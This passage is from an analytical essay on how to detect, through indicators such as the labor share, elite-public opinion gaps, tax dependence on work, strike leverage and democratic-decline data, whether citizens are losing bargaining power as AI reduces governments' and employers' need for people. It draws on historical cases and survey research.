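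That assumes the respondents are a random sample, but 16 percent of the founders and 7 percent of the donors replied, and the largest donors were the least likely to reply. Broockman says in *Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians or other traditional political* (PsyPost, 2018) that researchers know remarkably little about what economic elites think. The problem is worse for the heads of the leading AI companies, because there are too few of them to sample and anyone planning to act without the public's consent has good reason not to tell an interviewer.

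### Forecasts, knowledge and background

Many reported gaps between elites and the public are not about what people want. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults the same questions, and it published the results that October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. This 52-point gap is a difference in expectations, but it could easily end up in a dashboard of elite divergence.

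But the question was about what people expect to happen, which can differ from what they want. Anthropic also found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap doesn't seem to come mainly from the staff knowing more about current systems.

People who want the same thing can prefer different policies because their forecasts differ. Suppose two people both want the government to retrain workers whom AI replaces, but one expects AI to replace them in 2029 and the other in 2060. If a pollster asks whether the government should spend heavily on retraining now, the two will disagree. A better question would give everyone the same forecast, for example by asking what the government should do if AI could perform most office work within five years. Any remaining disagreement would more closely reflect a difference in what people want.

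Two surveys by the Pew Research Center show that groups with very different forecasts about AI can have similar policy preferences. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Only 17 percent of the adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the experts. But 58 percent of the adults and 56 percent of the experts were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

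But most AI experts don't run AI companies, and they may be closer to the public on this question than the people who do. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64 percent feared AI would cause job losses. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, over 70 percent wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how it is developed and used. To measure a preference gap, someone would have to ask the executives who make those decisions the same policy questions.

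A gap can also reflect who belongs to the elite. Suppose 70 percent of graduates and 30 percent of everyone else support a trade agreement. If 40 percent of the public and 95 percent of officials are graduates, support is 46 percent among the public and 68 percent among officials. The gap is 22 points, even though officials support the agreement at the same rate as other people with the same education.

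The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested this explanation with surveys of about 26,000 American foreign policy leaders and members of the public between 1975 and 2018. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) summarise his results in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. The correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from a high of 0.80 in 1986 to a low of 0.38 in 2016. Once Kertzer adjusted for demographic characteristics, it never fell below 0.76, so most of the apparent separation in 2016 came from demographic differences between the two samples.

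Kertzer also collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites and ordinary people, and found that the two groups reacted differently in only 12 percent. Guntermann and Lenz are less convinced by this, because a treatment that has no effect on the public can't show whether elites and the public think alike. They judged 139 of the comparisons relevant, and the experiment had a detectable effect on the public in only 28 of those. In those 28, the groups differed 43 percent of the time. On attitudes, though, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between elites and the public across a wider range of topics, even without adjusting for demographics.

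This supports Kertzer's main point, but using only adjusted figures would be a mistake. If leverage declined because people from ordinary backgrounds no longer reached positions of power, the change in the elite's composition would itself be the warning, and the adjustment would remove it.

Real gaps can last for decades without leading to anything worse. Weakliem's *Elite and Popular Opinion on Illegal Immigration, 1994–2018* found that elites consistently gave controlling immigration a lower priority than the public did. Elites were also more partisan than the public, so "the elite view" was an average of people who disagreed. In Verasight's 2023 survey, *Most say the gap between the public and elite is bigger*, 67 percent of Americans said that the people and the elite differ more than ordinary people differ among themselves. That may be a useful measure of distrust, but Kertzer's results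 suggest that such impressions exaggerate the gap.

### Politicians who misjudge the public

Politicians who want to follow public opinion can still fail because they misjudge it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) draws on 3,765 surveys from 2012 and 2014 that asked American state legislators and candidates to estimate support for policies in their own districts. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by over 20 percentage points on gun control. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one.

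Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that 81 percent thought the public was more conservative than it was. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. The explanation first proposed for the United States, that conservatives contact politicians more often, did not hold up well in these countries.

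Some of the error may come from how researchers ask the question. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) had 788 Canadian local politicians draw how their constituents were spread from left to right, instead of only estimating the average position. The drawings were about half as biased as the single estimates, though still too conservative. Unelected elites seem to err differently, by overestimating how much the public agrees with them. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) describes research by Alexander Furnas that found this bias among officials, lobbyists and media figures.

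This matters for early warning because a government can drift away from public opinion without its members wanting anything different or feeling freer to ignore voters. Broockman and Skovron found the bias even in very competitive districts, where politicians have the most to lose by misjudging people, so it's more likely an ordinary failure of information than a sign that politicians need their voters less.

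The remedy would then be easy. Broockman and Skovron cite experiments in which a single poll of constituents, or a few dozen phone calls from them, changed how legislators voted. If such polls and calls stopped changing votes after years of doing so, that would be a much better sign of lost leverage than any gap in preferences.

### Does elite opinion predict what happens next?

The best evidence that elite attitudes can give warning concerns attitudes to democracy. In *Democracies and Dictatorships in Latin America*, Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2013) examined twenty countries over more than half a century. They rated presidents, parties, armies, unions and other powerful actors on how radical their policy aims were and whether they valued democracy for its own sake, meaning that they would accept it even when it produced policies they disliked. Democracies were more likely to survive when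 these actors were committed to democracy and had moderate aims. A country's level of economic development was a much weaker predictor of survival.

A measure of commitment to democracy tracks what parties would do after losing an election, so it bears on whether elites would go ahead without the public's consent if they could. This differs from a preference gap, because two parties can disagree strongly about land reform and still both accept the result of an election.

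A later dataset, V-Party, applies a similar idea to political parties worldwide from 1970 to 2019. *Walking the Talk* (Medzihorsky and Lindberg, 2024) uses it to build an index of anti-pluralism. A party scores high if it shows little commitment to democratic rules, demonises its opponents, disrespects minority rights and encourages political violence. The ratings describe parties before an election. Parties with high scores were more likely to erode democracy once in power, so the index could give some warning before they govern.

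Hindsight may bias the evidence in both cases. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán's team relied largely on histories written after the events, and experts rated V-Party's parties long after most of the elections. Someone who knows that a party later dismantled the courts may remember its early speeches as more sinister than they seemed at the time. A fairer test would check how well the ratings experts made around 2020 predict the behavior of governments elected since. False alarms also seem likely, because many anti-pluralist parties never win power, or win it only with partners who restrain them.

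Still, this is a better basis for an indicator than disagreement over policy, and it becomes more important as citizens' leverage declines. Citizens have some protection against rulers who care nothing for democracy as long as the government needs them, but once it doesn't, they have little protection apart from what the rulers believe.

Early warning indicators should track how committed elites are to democracy rather than how far they differ from the public. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and ordinary people, the political scientist Curtis Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The usual measure would show hardly any gap between elites and the public here, but that doesn't mean elites are committed to democracy.

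### When the gap closes for the wrong reason

A preference gap can narrow because elites yield to the public or because the public comes to agree with them. For example, if elites favor a plan to replace most public services with automated ones and the public opposes it, the gap could narrow because elites drop the plan or because the public comes to support it.

| | Elite support | Public support | Gap |
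|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| If elites give way | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| If elites persuade the public | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Anyone who published only the gap would report the same progress in both cases. Studies of responsiveness have the same weakness. The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in *Power* (1974) that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want, so that no conflict becomes visible. People may also stop wanting what they no longer expect to get. If workers gave up hope of a secure job and told pollsters they didn't much mind, the gap between their stated preferences and their employers' would shrink.

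Technology companies have already shown they can mobilise the public quickly. Broockman and colleagues recall that in 2012 Google, Wikipedia and others asked visitors to their websites to oppose a bill that would have made them liable for hosting pirated content. A flood of messages reached Congress, and support for the bill collapsed. The companies may have changed people's minds, or merely told them about something they would have disliked anyway. Either way, a record of the episode would show legislators responding to citizens, even though much of the initiative came from the companies.

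Persuasion can benefit the public, as it did when doctors convinced most people that smoking is dangerous. Researchers could test whether a new opinion survives once people have heard a good case against it and know who paid to promote it. They should also publish elite and public opinion separately, so that readers can see which changed.

AI systems could make this gap harder to use as a warning, because they might influence elites and the public at once. If legislators and voters consulted similar AI assistants, and the assistants leaned slightly towards one answer, both groups would drift in the same direction and no gap would open, even if nobody intended it. Researchers could detect such a drift by randomly assigning people to different assistants, or to none, and comparing their opinions some months later. They would have to start while they can still find a large enough comparison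 group of people who don't rely on these systems.

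## When people lost or regained leverage in the past, which signs came first?

We can use past changes in bargaining power to test whether any of the four indicators would have warned people. The test is only partial because nobody collected most of these statistics at the time, but we can roughly date several cases in which groups lost their leverage for good or regained it.

### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

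Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent while the real wage rose by only 12 percent, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009). Over the next 60 years, wages grew by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent. Allen estimates that the labor share fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, and had recovered by around 1900. He argues that new technology made capital very profitable, owners invested much of the profit, and eventually there was enough machinery for wages to keep up with productivity.

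If this is right, the labor share signalled a real but temporary loss. But the share may hardly have fallen. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) recalculated it with newer data and a different price index. The labor share depends on the price of output, but Allen had adjusted wages for the cost of living because good figures for output prices did not yet exist. The choice of index matters because the prices of British products such as cotton cloth were falling quickly, while the cost of living was not.

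| Britain, 1800 to 1840 | Change | Implied labor share in 1840 (55.8% in 1800) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +26% | |
| Wages, adjusted for the cost of living | +16% | 51% |
| Wages, adjusted for the price of output | +34% | 59% |

Allen also checked his result at current prices and found that the share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, so the dispute is partly about the output figures. But his later estimates, which Crafts reports, put the share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts is probably closer to the truth. Some 180 years later, economists were still arguing about whether this indicator had moved.

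The national figure also doesn't show that one group, the hand-loom weavers, lost its leverage. Crafts describes how they at first gained from automation. Machines made yarn plentiful but people still had to weave it, so a weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 pay was back to 75 pence. This resembles the case in Restrepo's model where people who do the last bottleneck tasks earn a premium until a machine can do those tasks too.

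Weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. There were 37,000 weavers in 1780, 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850, so anyone counting jobs in 1820 would have seen a thriving trade, although pay had peaked 15 years earlier. American payroll data on young office workers show the opposite order. Hiring has fallen while pay has hardly changed. One likely reason is that merchants paid weavers by the piece and could cut the rate at once, whereas modern employers rarely cut salaries. An indicator that tracked only pay or only employment would therefore miss one of these cases for years.

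Landowners also suffered a lasting loss, and in their case a falling share of income did give early warning. Rent fell from 22 percent of national income in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860, mostly because the rest of the economy grew. Yet the House of Lords, which landowners dominated, kept its veto over legislation until 1911. A group can evidently keep political power for decades after the economy comes to depend on it less.

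### How British workers got the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites shared power because they feared revolution. Elites could promise to spend more on the poor, but people knew they could break that promise once the threat had passed. In their account, giving people the vote was more credible because it made their temporary leverage more durable, so they could defend their gains later.

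Events before the Reform Act of 1832 fit the argument fairly well. Farm laborers in southern England began rioting in 1830, and Crafts cites evidence that they were reacting to threshing machines, which had taken away their winter earnings. The laborers had lost leverage over farmers but still had some over the government, since they could burn barns and most of the countryside had no professional police. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831.

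However, the act mostly gave the vote to the middle class, and in 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief much harsher. Many urban working men got the vote in 1867, many rural ones in 1884, and nearly all remaining men, along with many women, in 1918. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a rival explanation: part of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians compete by offering public services, such as sanitation, instead of favors. If they are right, workers' gaining the vote is weaker evidence that they had leverage.

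The timing casts doubt on the labor share as a measure of political power. Wages began to catch up around 1840, before most workers could vote, and the labor share was near its lowest, by Allen's estimate, while the vote spread. The harsher poor relief of 1834 is also hard to interpret, because it came shortly before wages improved and a generation before urban workers gained political power. Treating it as a warning of permanent loss would have been a mistake for workers in general, though not for the weavers.

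### Governments that live on oil

The intelligence curse rests on a comparison with states that need their people less because they have oil. Michael Ross tested the political side of this comparison in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after controlling for income and other differences. Ross suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, they can afford stronger security forces, and oil wealth does not draw people into the kinds of education and work that help them organise.

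Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states might have been undemocratic for other reasons. For instance, a government too weak to collect taxes may depend on oil because it has no other revenue. They followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, rather than comparing countries with one another. They found that rising oil income did not generally make a country less democratic.

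Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that this long period combines two different situations. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and began to collect most of the profit themselves, and from then on oil did hinder transitions to democracy. The reply is persuasive because it explains both results, and because oil's effect changed when governments' revenue did. But it supports a narrower claim than people often make. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies.

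Welfare attrition would have performed worst of the four indicators here. Oil monarchies in the Gulf have generally paid their citizens generous benefits, and when protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending. Its rulers still feared revolt, so citizens had some leverage, but the size of their benefits was a poor measure of it. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024 without abolishing the welfare state. The labor share would not have helped much either, because oil income lowers it in any country, democratic or not. The share of government revenue that comes from taxing people would have been a better sign, because it falls when a government first acquires oil money.

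Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that rates how democratic countries are, still gives it one of the three highest scores in the world (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). Norway already had strong institutions before it found the oil, and they probably mattered a great deal. But it also saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays for most of its spending with ordinary taxes, and most Norwegian adults work. Its case shows that a democracy with another source of money can choose to keep depending on its citizens, but not that a democracy would survive if it had stopped depending on them.

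### When states needed soldiers

For about a century, powerful states needed millions of soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and attributed the rise and fall of mass armies largely to technology. Railways let governments move and feed huge forces in the 19th century. In the late 20th century, accurate long-range weapons made such forces less useful. This may be the closest historical parallel to AI, because a new technology reduced states' need for their own people.

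People gained a good deal while governments needed them as soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage find that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that didn't, and that extending the vote had little effect by itself. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

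In their view, the war convinced people that if the state conscripts poor men's lives, it is only fair that it also conscript rich men's money. They do not think that soldiers simply demanded something in return for their service. If they are right, public opinion could have changed tax policy even if no soldier had threatened to stop fighting. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that needs people to fight has a strong reason to persuade them that the burden is fair.

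Taxes on the rich fell after armies shrank. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, ended the draft in 1973, and cut its top tax rate from 70 to 50 percent in 1982 and to 28 percent by 1988. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, and its top rate on earnings fell from 83 to 60 percent in 1979. If the end of the draft was the early sign, it came 9 years before the tax cut in the United States and 16 years before it in Britain. But Congress had already cut the top rate from 91 to 70 percent in the mid-1960s, while it was still drafting men. By the 1980s, many economists and voters had also come to believe that high rates harmed growth, which may help explain the later cuts.

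Neither country took away the vote, and social spending kept growing. A warning in 1973 that citizens were about to lose their political rights would have been wrong, at least for the following half century. Governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so people who lost one source of leverage kept the others.

### The decline of unions

In the United States the decline of unions was long and fairly well documented, so we can put several signs in order.

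| Sign | When it fell |
|---|---|
| Union membership | From about a third of employees in the mid-1950s to a fifth in 1983 and a tenth today |
| Unions' share of political action committee donations to Democrats | From 90% in 1968 to 40% in 1980 |
| Strikes by 1,000 or more workers | From almost 300 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 100 in 1982 |
| Workers' extra pay above the going rate | From the early 1980s |
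| Labor share | Mostly after 2000 |

Union membership began to fall more than 40 years before the sustained drop in the labor share, and large strikes became less common about 20 years before it. This is the best evidence in these cases that another indicator could give earlier warning than the labor share.

A warning that comes 40 years early is easy to dismiss. American wages grew quickly for nearly two decades after union membership peaked, so an alarm in 1955 would have seemed absurd by 1970. Membership and strikes are also ambiguous signs. Some of the decline in membership reflects the movement of jobs from factories to services, and strikes can be rare either because workers are too weak to strike or because employers give way before one starts.

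Evidence from other rich countries suggests that falling union membership is often a false alarm, at least if the labor share is the test. Across the OECD, membership fell from about 30 percent of employees in 1985 to 16 percent in the late 2010s. Yet Gutiérrez and Piton found little decline in the labor share of most advanced economies outside the United States once they excluded housing. One reason may be that some countries legally extend union agreements to workers who aren't members. In France, only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but union agreements cover nearly all employees. French workers can keep what unions win for them as long as the state keeps extending those agreements, so their position depends more on political leverage than on the threat of a strike.

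### How often does democracy recover?

The cases so far are few and hand-picked. Political scientists have a much larger sample for one kind of loss, the decline of democracy. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) covers every such decline from 1900 to 2022, using V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1.

A decline begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score clearly turns upward or stays roughly level for five years. If a substantial improvement starts within five years of that end, the whole episode counts as a turnaround (a "U-turn" in later versions of the research). Of 204 completed declines, 98 (48 percent) turned around. Nord (2025) updates the count to 102 of 198 (52 percent).

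A fall of 0.10 was followed by lasting loss about half the time, which makes it a more reliable warning than most of the financial indicators discussed earlier. In some of the other cases, people may have heeded the warning and prevented a lasting loss.

The recovery rate seems even higher for recent decades, at 32 of 46 completed declines since the mid-1990s, or 70 percent, but another 40 declines had not yet ended or were too recent to classify. Counting only completed declines overrepresents quick recoveries, because a long decline is left out until it ends. If none of the 40 turned around, the recent rate would drop to 37 percent.

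Nord and colleagues also report that 93 percent of turnarounds restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. The figure is high partly because a country counts as restored if it ends less than 0.10 below its starting point. The average fall was 0.24, so a country with an average loss could qualify by regaining about 60 percent of it. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) also point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that more than half of the simple restorations began and ended in countries that were not democracies.

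Bianchi and colleagues checked how long the recoveries lasted, counting only countries that had returned to democracy. Of the countries that recovered before 1994, 82 percent held their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Only two of the 21 recoveries since then lasted that long, those in Mali and Malawi, and neither country was still a democracy by the sixth year. The test is demanding, since a country can slip from its regained level and remain a democracy. But *Democratic Resilience in the United States* similarly concludes that few if any recovering countries have regained their earlier quality of democracy.

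The speed of the decline matters too. In an average turnaround the score fell for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and rose for 3.7. The seven countries that recovered only partly had declined for 5.6 years on average, from 0.56 to 0.14, then rose only to 0.30. The sample is small, but the reason Nord and colleagues give for slow recoveries is plausible. A junta that suspends parliament for a year leaves behind members and staff who know how to run it, while a government that spends years packing the courts and silencing civic groups leaves no such people in place. Gradual disempowerment would be more like the second case.

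Slow declines leave more time to respond. If the score falls steadily, average and slower declines both pass 0.10 during the second year, and V-Dem publishes its ratings the following March. People would then have about eight months before an average decline reached the bottom, but more than three years in the slower cases. They might not use that time well. Somer and McCoy (2026) observe in *Alarm or Caution?* that democracy's defenders often disagree about how urgent the threat is when the erosion is gradual.

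### The first signs of democratic decline

Elections, the most visible form of citizens' leverage, tend to deteriorate late. Governments usually attack the media and civic organisations first, according to Nord and Lindberg (2025). Nord and colleagues (2026) found that among the 44 countries in decline in 2025, censorship had worsened in 32 and repression of civic groups in 30, while elections had become less free and fair in 20. They found the same order in the United States, where the score for Congress's ability to check the president fell by a third in 2025 and the scores for elections stayed level.

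In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg looked for signs that came before any decline. They compared countries that Freedom House, another organisation that rates democracies, had classed as free in 2013 but no longer did by 2024 with those that had kept that status. The biggest difference in 2013 was that the countries that later declined offered less economic opportunity. This is some evidence that economic weakness can precede political loss, though it is only a correlation. Among countries that were already only partly free, election scores did not predict decline.

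All of these ratings involve judgment. Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* notes that V-Dem's experts answer set questions about each country but don't have to explain their answers. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes a continuing dispute about whether democracy worldwide is retreating or has merely stopped advancing. Like the slope in responsiveness studies, these scores could also stay high for years after a government stopped needing its citizens.

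### The dates together

A dash means that no usable data exist.

| Case | Change in leverage | Labor share | Political responsiveness | Welfare support | Elite-preference divergence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hand-loom weavers | Lost after 1805 | National figure hid it | – | Harsher relief from 1834 | – | None |
| British workers in general | Weak bargaining position until about 1840, votes from 1867 | Fell until mid-century (Allen) or hardly changed (Crafts) | – | Harsher relief from 1834 | – | Wages from about 1840 |
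| Citizens of oil autocracies | Weakened in the 1970s | Low because of oil | – | Often grew | – | Rare |
| American soldiers | Gained from 1917, lost by 1973 | No sustained fall until after 2000 | – | Kept growing overall | – | None, but the vote survived |
| American union members | Lost from the mid-1950s | Fell mostly after 2000 | Data start in 1981 | Cash aid shrank after 1996 | – | None so far |
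| Citizens of declining democracies | Various dates, 1900 to 2023 | – | – | – | – | 46% after democracy broke down |

The last figure comes from Nord and Lindberg and covers only declines that began in democracies. Political responsiveness and elite preferences, two of the four indicators, have almost no historical record, so we can't tell from these cases whether they would have given warning. The labor share gave a late signal, a disputed one or none in every case where we can check it. Welfare support moved in both directions. The more useful early signs were more directly tied to bargaining: what a particular group could charge for its work, how many workers could strike together, how many soldiers the state needed and where its revenue came from.

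### People were still needed

In every recovery, the powerful still needed people for something. British factory owners bought more machines, but the machines needed operators. Parliament could not police the countryside without local people's cooperation. When citizens reversed a democratic decline, they often combined mass protest with a united opposition and support from judges, according to Nord and Lindberg. Such protest works partly because a government needs officials to carry out its orders, police to enforce them and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse.

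AI could weaken all of these sources of leverage at once, which no earlier technology did. The weavers' children could work in factories, and men the army no longer drafted still paid taxes. Historical recovery rates are therefore probably too optimistic for a society in which AI does most of the work, including that of officials and police. The record of lasting losses, such as the weavers', seems more likely to apply.

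It is harder to say how long political rights would last. Americans have kept the vote for about 50 years since their country's mass army ended, which could mean that democratic institutions sustain themselves once people are used to them. But governments have needed their citizens' work and taxes throughout that time, so this fits Duvenaud's view that rights last while people are useful equally well.

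## Are there more direct measures of leverage?

A direct measure of leverage would show what would happen if people withheld their cooperation. In the bargaining example, that was the drop in output from 100 with the worker to 40, or later 80, without her. The labor share, welfare support and policy outcomes instead measure what people get, and surveys of elites measure what the powerful would like them to get. A few other statistics come closer to measuring leverage, but most would require collecting new data.

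### Taxes on work

A government that gets most of its money from taxing people's work would struggle to fund itself if they stopped working. The table shows personal income tax and social security contributions as a share of total tax revenue, using approximate OECD figures for recent years.

| Country | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|
| United States | 65% |
| Germany | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 50% |
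| Chile | 15% |

Saudi Arabia has no income tax on wages, and oil supplied about 60 percent of its government's revenue in 2024.

These data are good and fairly prompt, but the level of the share is a poor guide to dependence. Chile, a democracy, relies heavily on sales taxes, which people mostly pay out of their wages, so its government would lose far more than 15 percent of its revenue if workers stopped working. Company profits also depend on workers in all these countries, so the table understates how much revenue governments would lose if workers generally refused to work.

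A change in the share is more informative, but only alongside total revenue. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40 percent and profits at 20 percent, and workers receive 60 of an output of 100. It collects 24 from wages and 8 from profits, for a total of 32. If AI then did all the work, the share from wages would fall to zero whatever happened to output. If output stayed at 100, total revenue would fall to 20, and the government would be much worse off without workers. If output rose to 160, the tax on profits alone would raise 32, and the government would no longer need workers to maintain its revenue.

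*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an early stage of this process in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less. Output grows by 12 percent, but the budget deficit before interest payments rises by nearly 1 percent of value added, almost entirely because income shifts from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. The deficit grows over three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg or the Netherlands.

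This assumes that public services expand as people demand more of them. If governments keep services at their present level, the deficit falls by 1.5 points instead. Bastani and colleagues also find that if benefits rise only with prices or wages, the savings more than cover the extra deficit. A government could therefore balance its budget by letting benefits grow more slowly than the economy. No benefit would lose purchasing power, so the measure of real value used for welfare attrition would not detect this.

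The model suggests that governments may at first need workers' taxes more as automation proceeds, because no other revenue has replaced what was lost. Governments would then have a reason to protect jobs or to tax capital more. The worrying combination is a falling share of tax revenue from work and a comfortable budget. Even that could be a false alarm, because the figures would be the same if voters had succeeded in getting AI taxed.

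Countries that import their AI might never show this pattern. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models such a country, where much of the profit from AI goes abroad as licence fees. Corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss these fees, which can be taxed effectively only where the sale takes place or as the payment leaves the country. The government would still depend on its citizens' taxes, so the indicator would look healthy. But in the baseline case, foreigners would come to own about 70 percent of the country's capital, and the government that citizens had leverage over would have less to give them.

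### What a strike can still stop

Strikes test more directly how much production depends on workers. A simple measure would be the share of output lost divided by the share of workers on strike. If a tenth of the workers walk out and output falls by 8 percent, the ratio is 0.8. If a similar walkout ten years later lowers output by 2 percent, the ratio has dropped to 0.2. US statistics record the number of large strikes, the workers involved and the days lost, but not the lost output, so researchers would have to estimate that industry by industry.

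On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. Some terminals were already partly automated. In Virginia, for example, cranes stacked containers without a driver on board. These terminals closed too, because people still had to unload the ships. After three days the employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and the dockworkers went back. Cargo has to pass through every step, so whoever controls one step can stop the port, even if machines do all the others.

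In the American telephone strike of 1983, by contrast, roughly 675,000 workers stayed out for three weeks, but most callers hardly noticed. Switching equipment connected the calls that people dialed themselves, and managers filled in for some of the operators. Repairs and new installations fell behind, but customers could wait for those. The share of tasks that machines can do is therefore a poor predictor of how much disruption a strike will cause, and the urgency of the remaining tasks matters more.

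Strikes are also a biased sample. Workers choose moments when a stoppage will hurt, and employers prepare for it. (Many importers had brought their shipments forward in the summer of 2024.)

Unplanned absences avoid some of this bias. The economists Simon Jäger, Jörg Heining and Nathan Lazarus studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. The remaining staff's pay rose on average after a death, and it rose more where few outsiders had the dead worker's skills. Their pay should not have changed if employers could easily hire equally good replacements. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing an employer's fallback. If researchers repeated the study every few years and the effect shrank, workers would probably be getting easier to replace, whether with other people or with machines. Researchers would learn little about the leverage of a group this way, though.

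### Orders that people can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. These forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do, and individual members can refuse orders.

On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within about three hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly. Machines in place of those soldiers and police would not have held back unless someone had designed them to.

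The ideal statistic would be the smallest number of people who must cooperate for such an order to succeed. No government publishes that number, and most would treat it as a secret. NATO publishes how its members divide their military spending between personnel and equipment, but a falling personnel share can be a false alarm, because a country that is rearming can spend a smaller share on personnel while recruiting more soldiers. A more dangerous error would be to miss a real loss of leverage, which could happen if an army kept all its soldiers but acquired the means to clear a square with a few dozen operators.

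Wars may also be a misleading guide to how much a state needs people to control its own population. Ukraine built one of the world's largest drone forces and still had to lower its minimum draft age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of soldiers. Holding a front against another army probably takes far more people than controlling an unarmed crowd, so a state could need its citizens to defend it for years after it stopped needing them to police one another.

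### Measuring AI's influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several metrics that concern AI itself. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest the proportion of popular content that people still create. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security.

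AI's share of GDP is the hardest of these to define. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* that existing accounts can't separate an AI system's contribution to a joint task from a human specialist's. One method they suggest is the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined.

| | At first | After the AI improves |
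|---|---|---|
| Lawyer and AI together | 100 | 100 |
| Lawyer alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 30 | 65 |
| Lawyer's share by the Shapley method | 65 | 47.5 |
| Loss if the lawyer leaves | 70 | 35 |

Before the improvement, the lawyer adds 60 if she joins first and 70 if she joins second, so her share is the average, 65. After it, her share falls by about a quarter, but the loss if she leaves falls by half. Even a perfect measure of AI's share would therefore understate her loss of leverage, and an imperfect one might be further off. AI companies' revenue would be easier to measure, but competition could make AI so cheap that revenue would understate how much people depend on it. Tap water, for example, is a tiny part of GDP because it is cheap, even though cities depend on it.

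The complexity of laws is much easier to study, since statutes are public and go back a long way. But laws were growing longer and more tangled well before AI, and an AI system could draft a readable law that serves nobody's interests. A better test would be to have legislators predict, without AI help, what a law they had passed would do in a few specific cases. If they increasingly got this wrong, they would be losing the ability to use the power they formally have. That is a serious problem, but a different one from people no longer being needed.

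Some data on AI's role in government already exist. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which listed more than 1,700 in 2024. The inventories leave out intelligence agencies and individual military uses, which matter a good deal here. An agency may also rely on AI for every decision but still need an official to approve each one, so the officials could stop its work tomorrow. A count of AI uses therefore doesn't measure leverage, which depends on what would happen without the people.

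*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), is an attempt to combine such measures. It would track the power of groups such as technology companies, governments and civil society, including what their power is based on, how they use it, what it extends to and how strong it is. One definition it draws on, from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is closer to leverage than any measure of income: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

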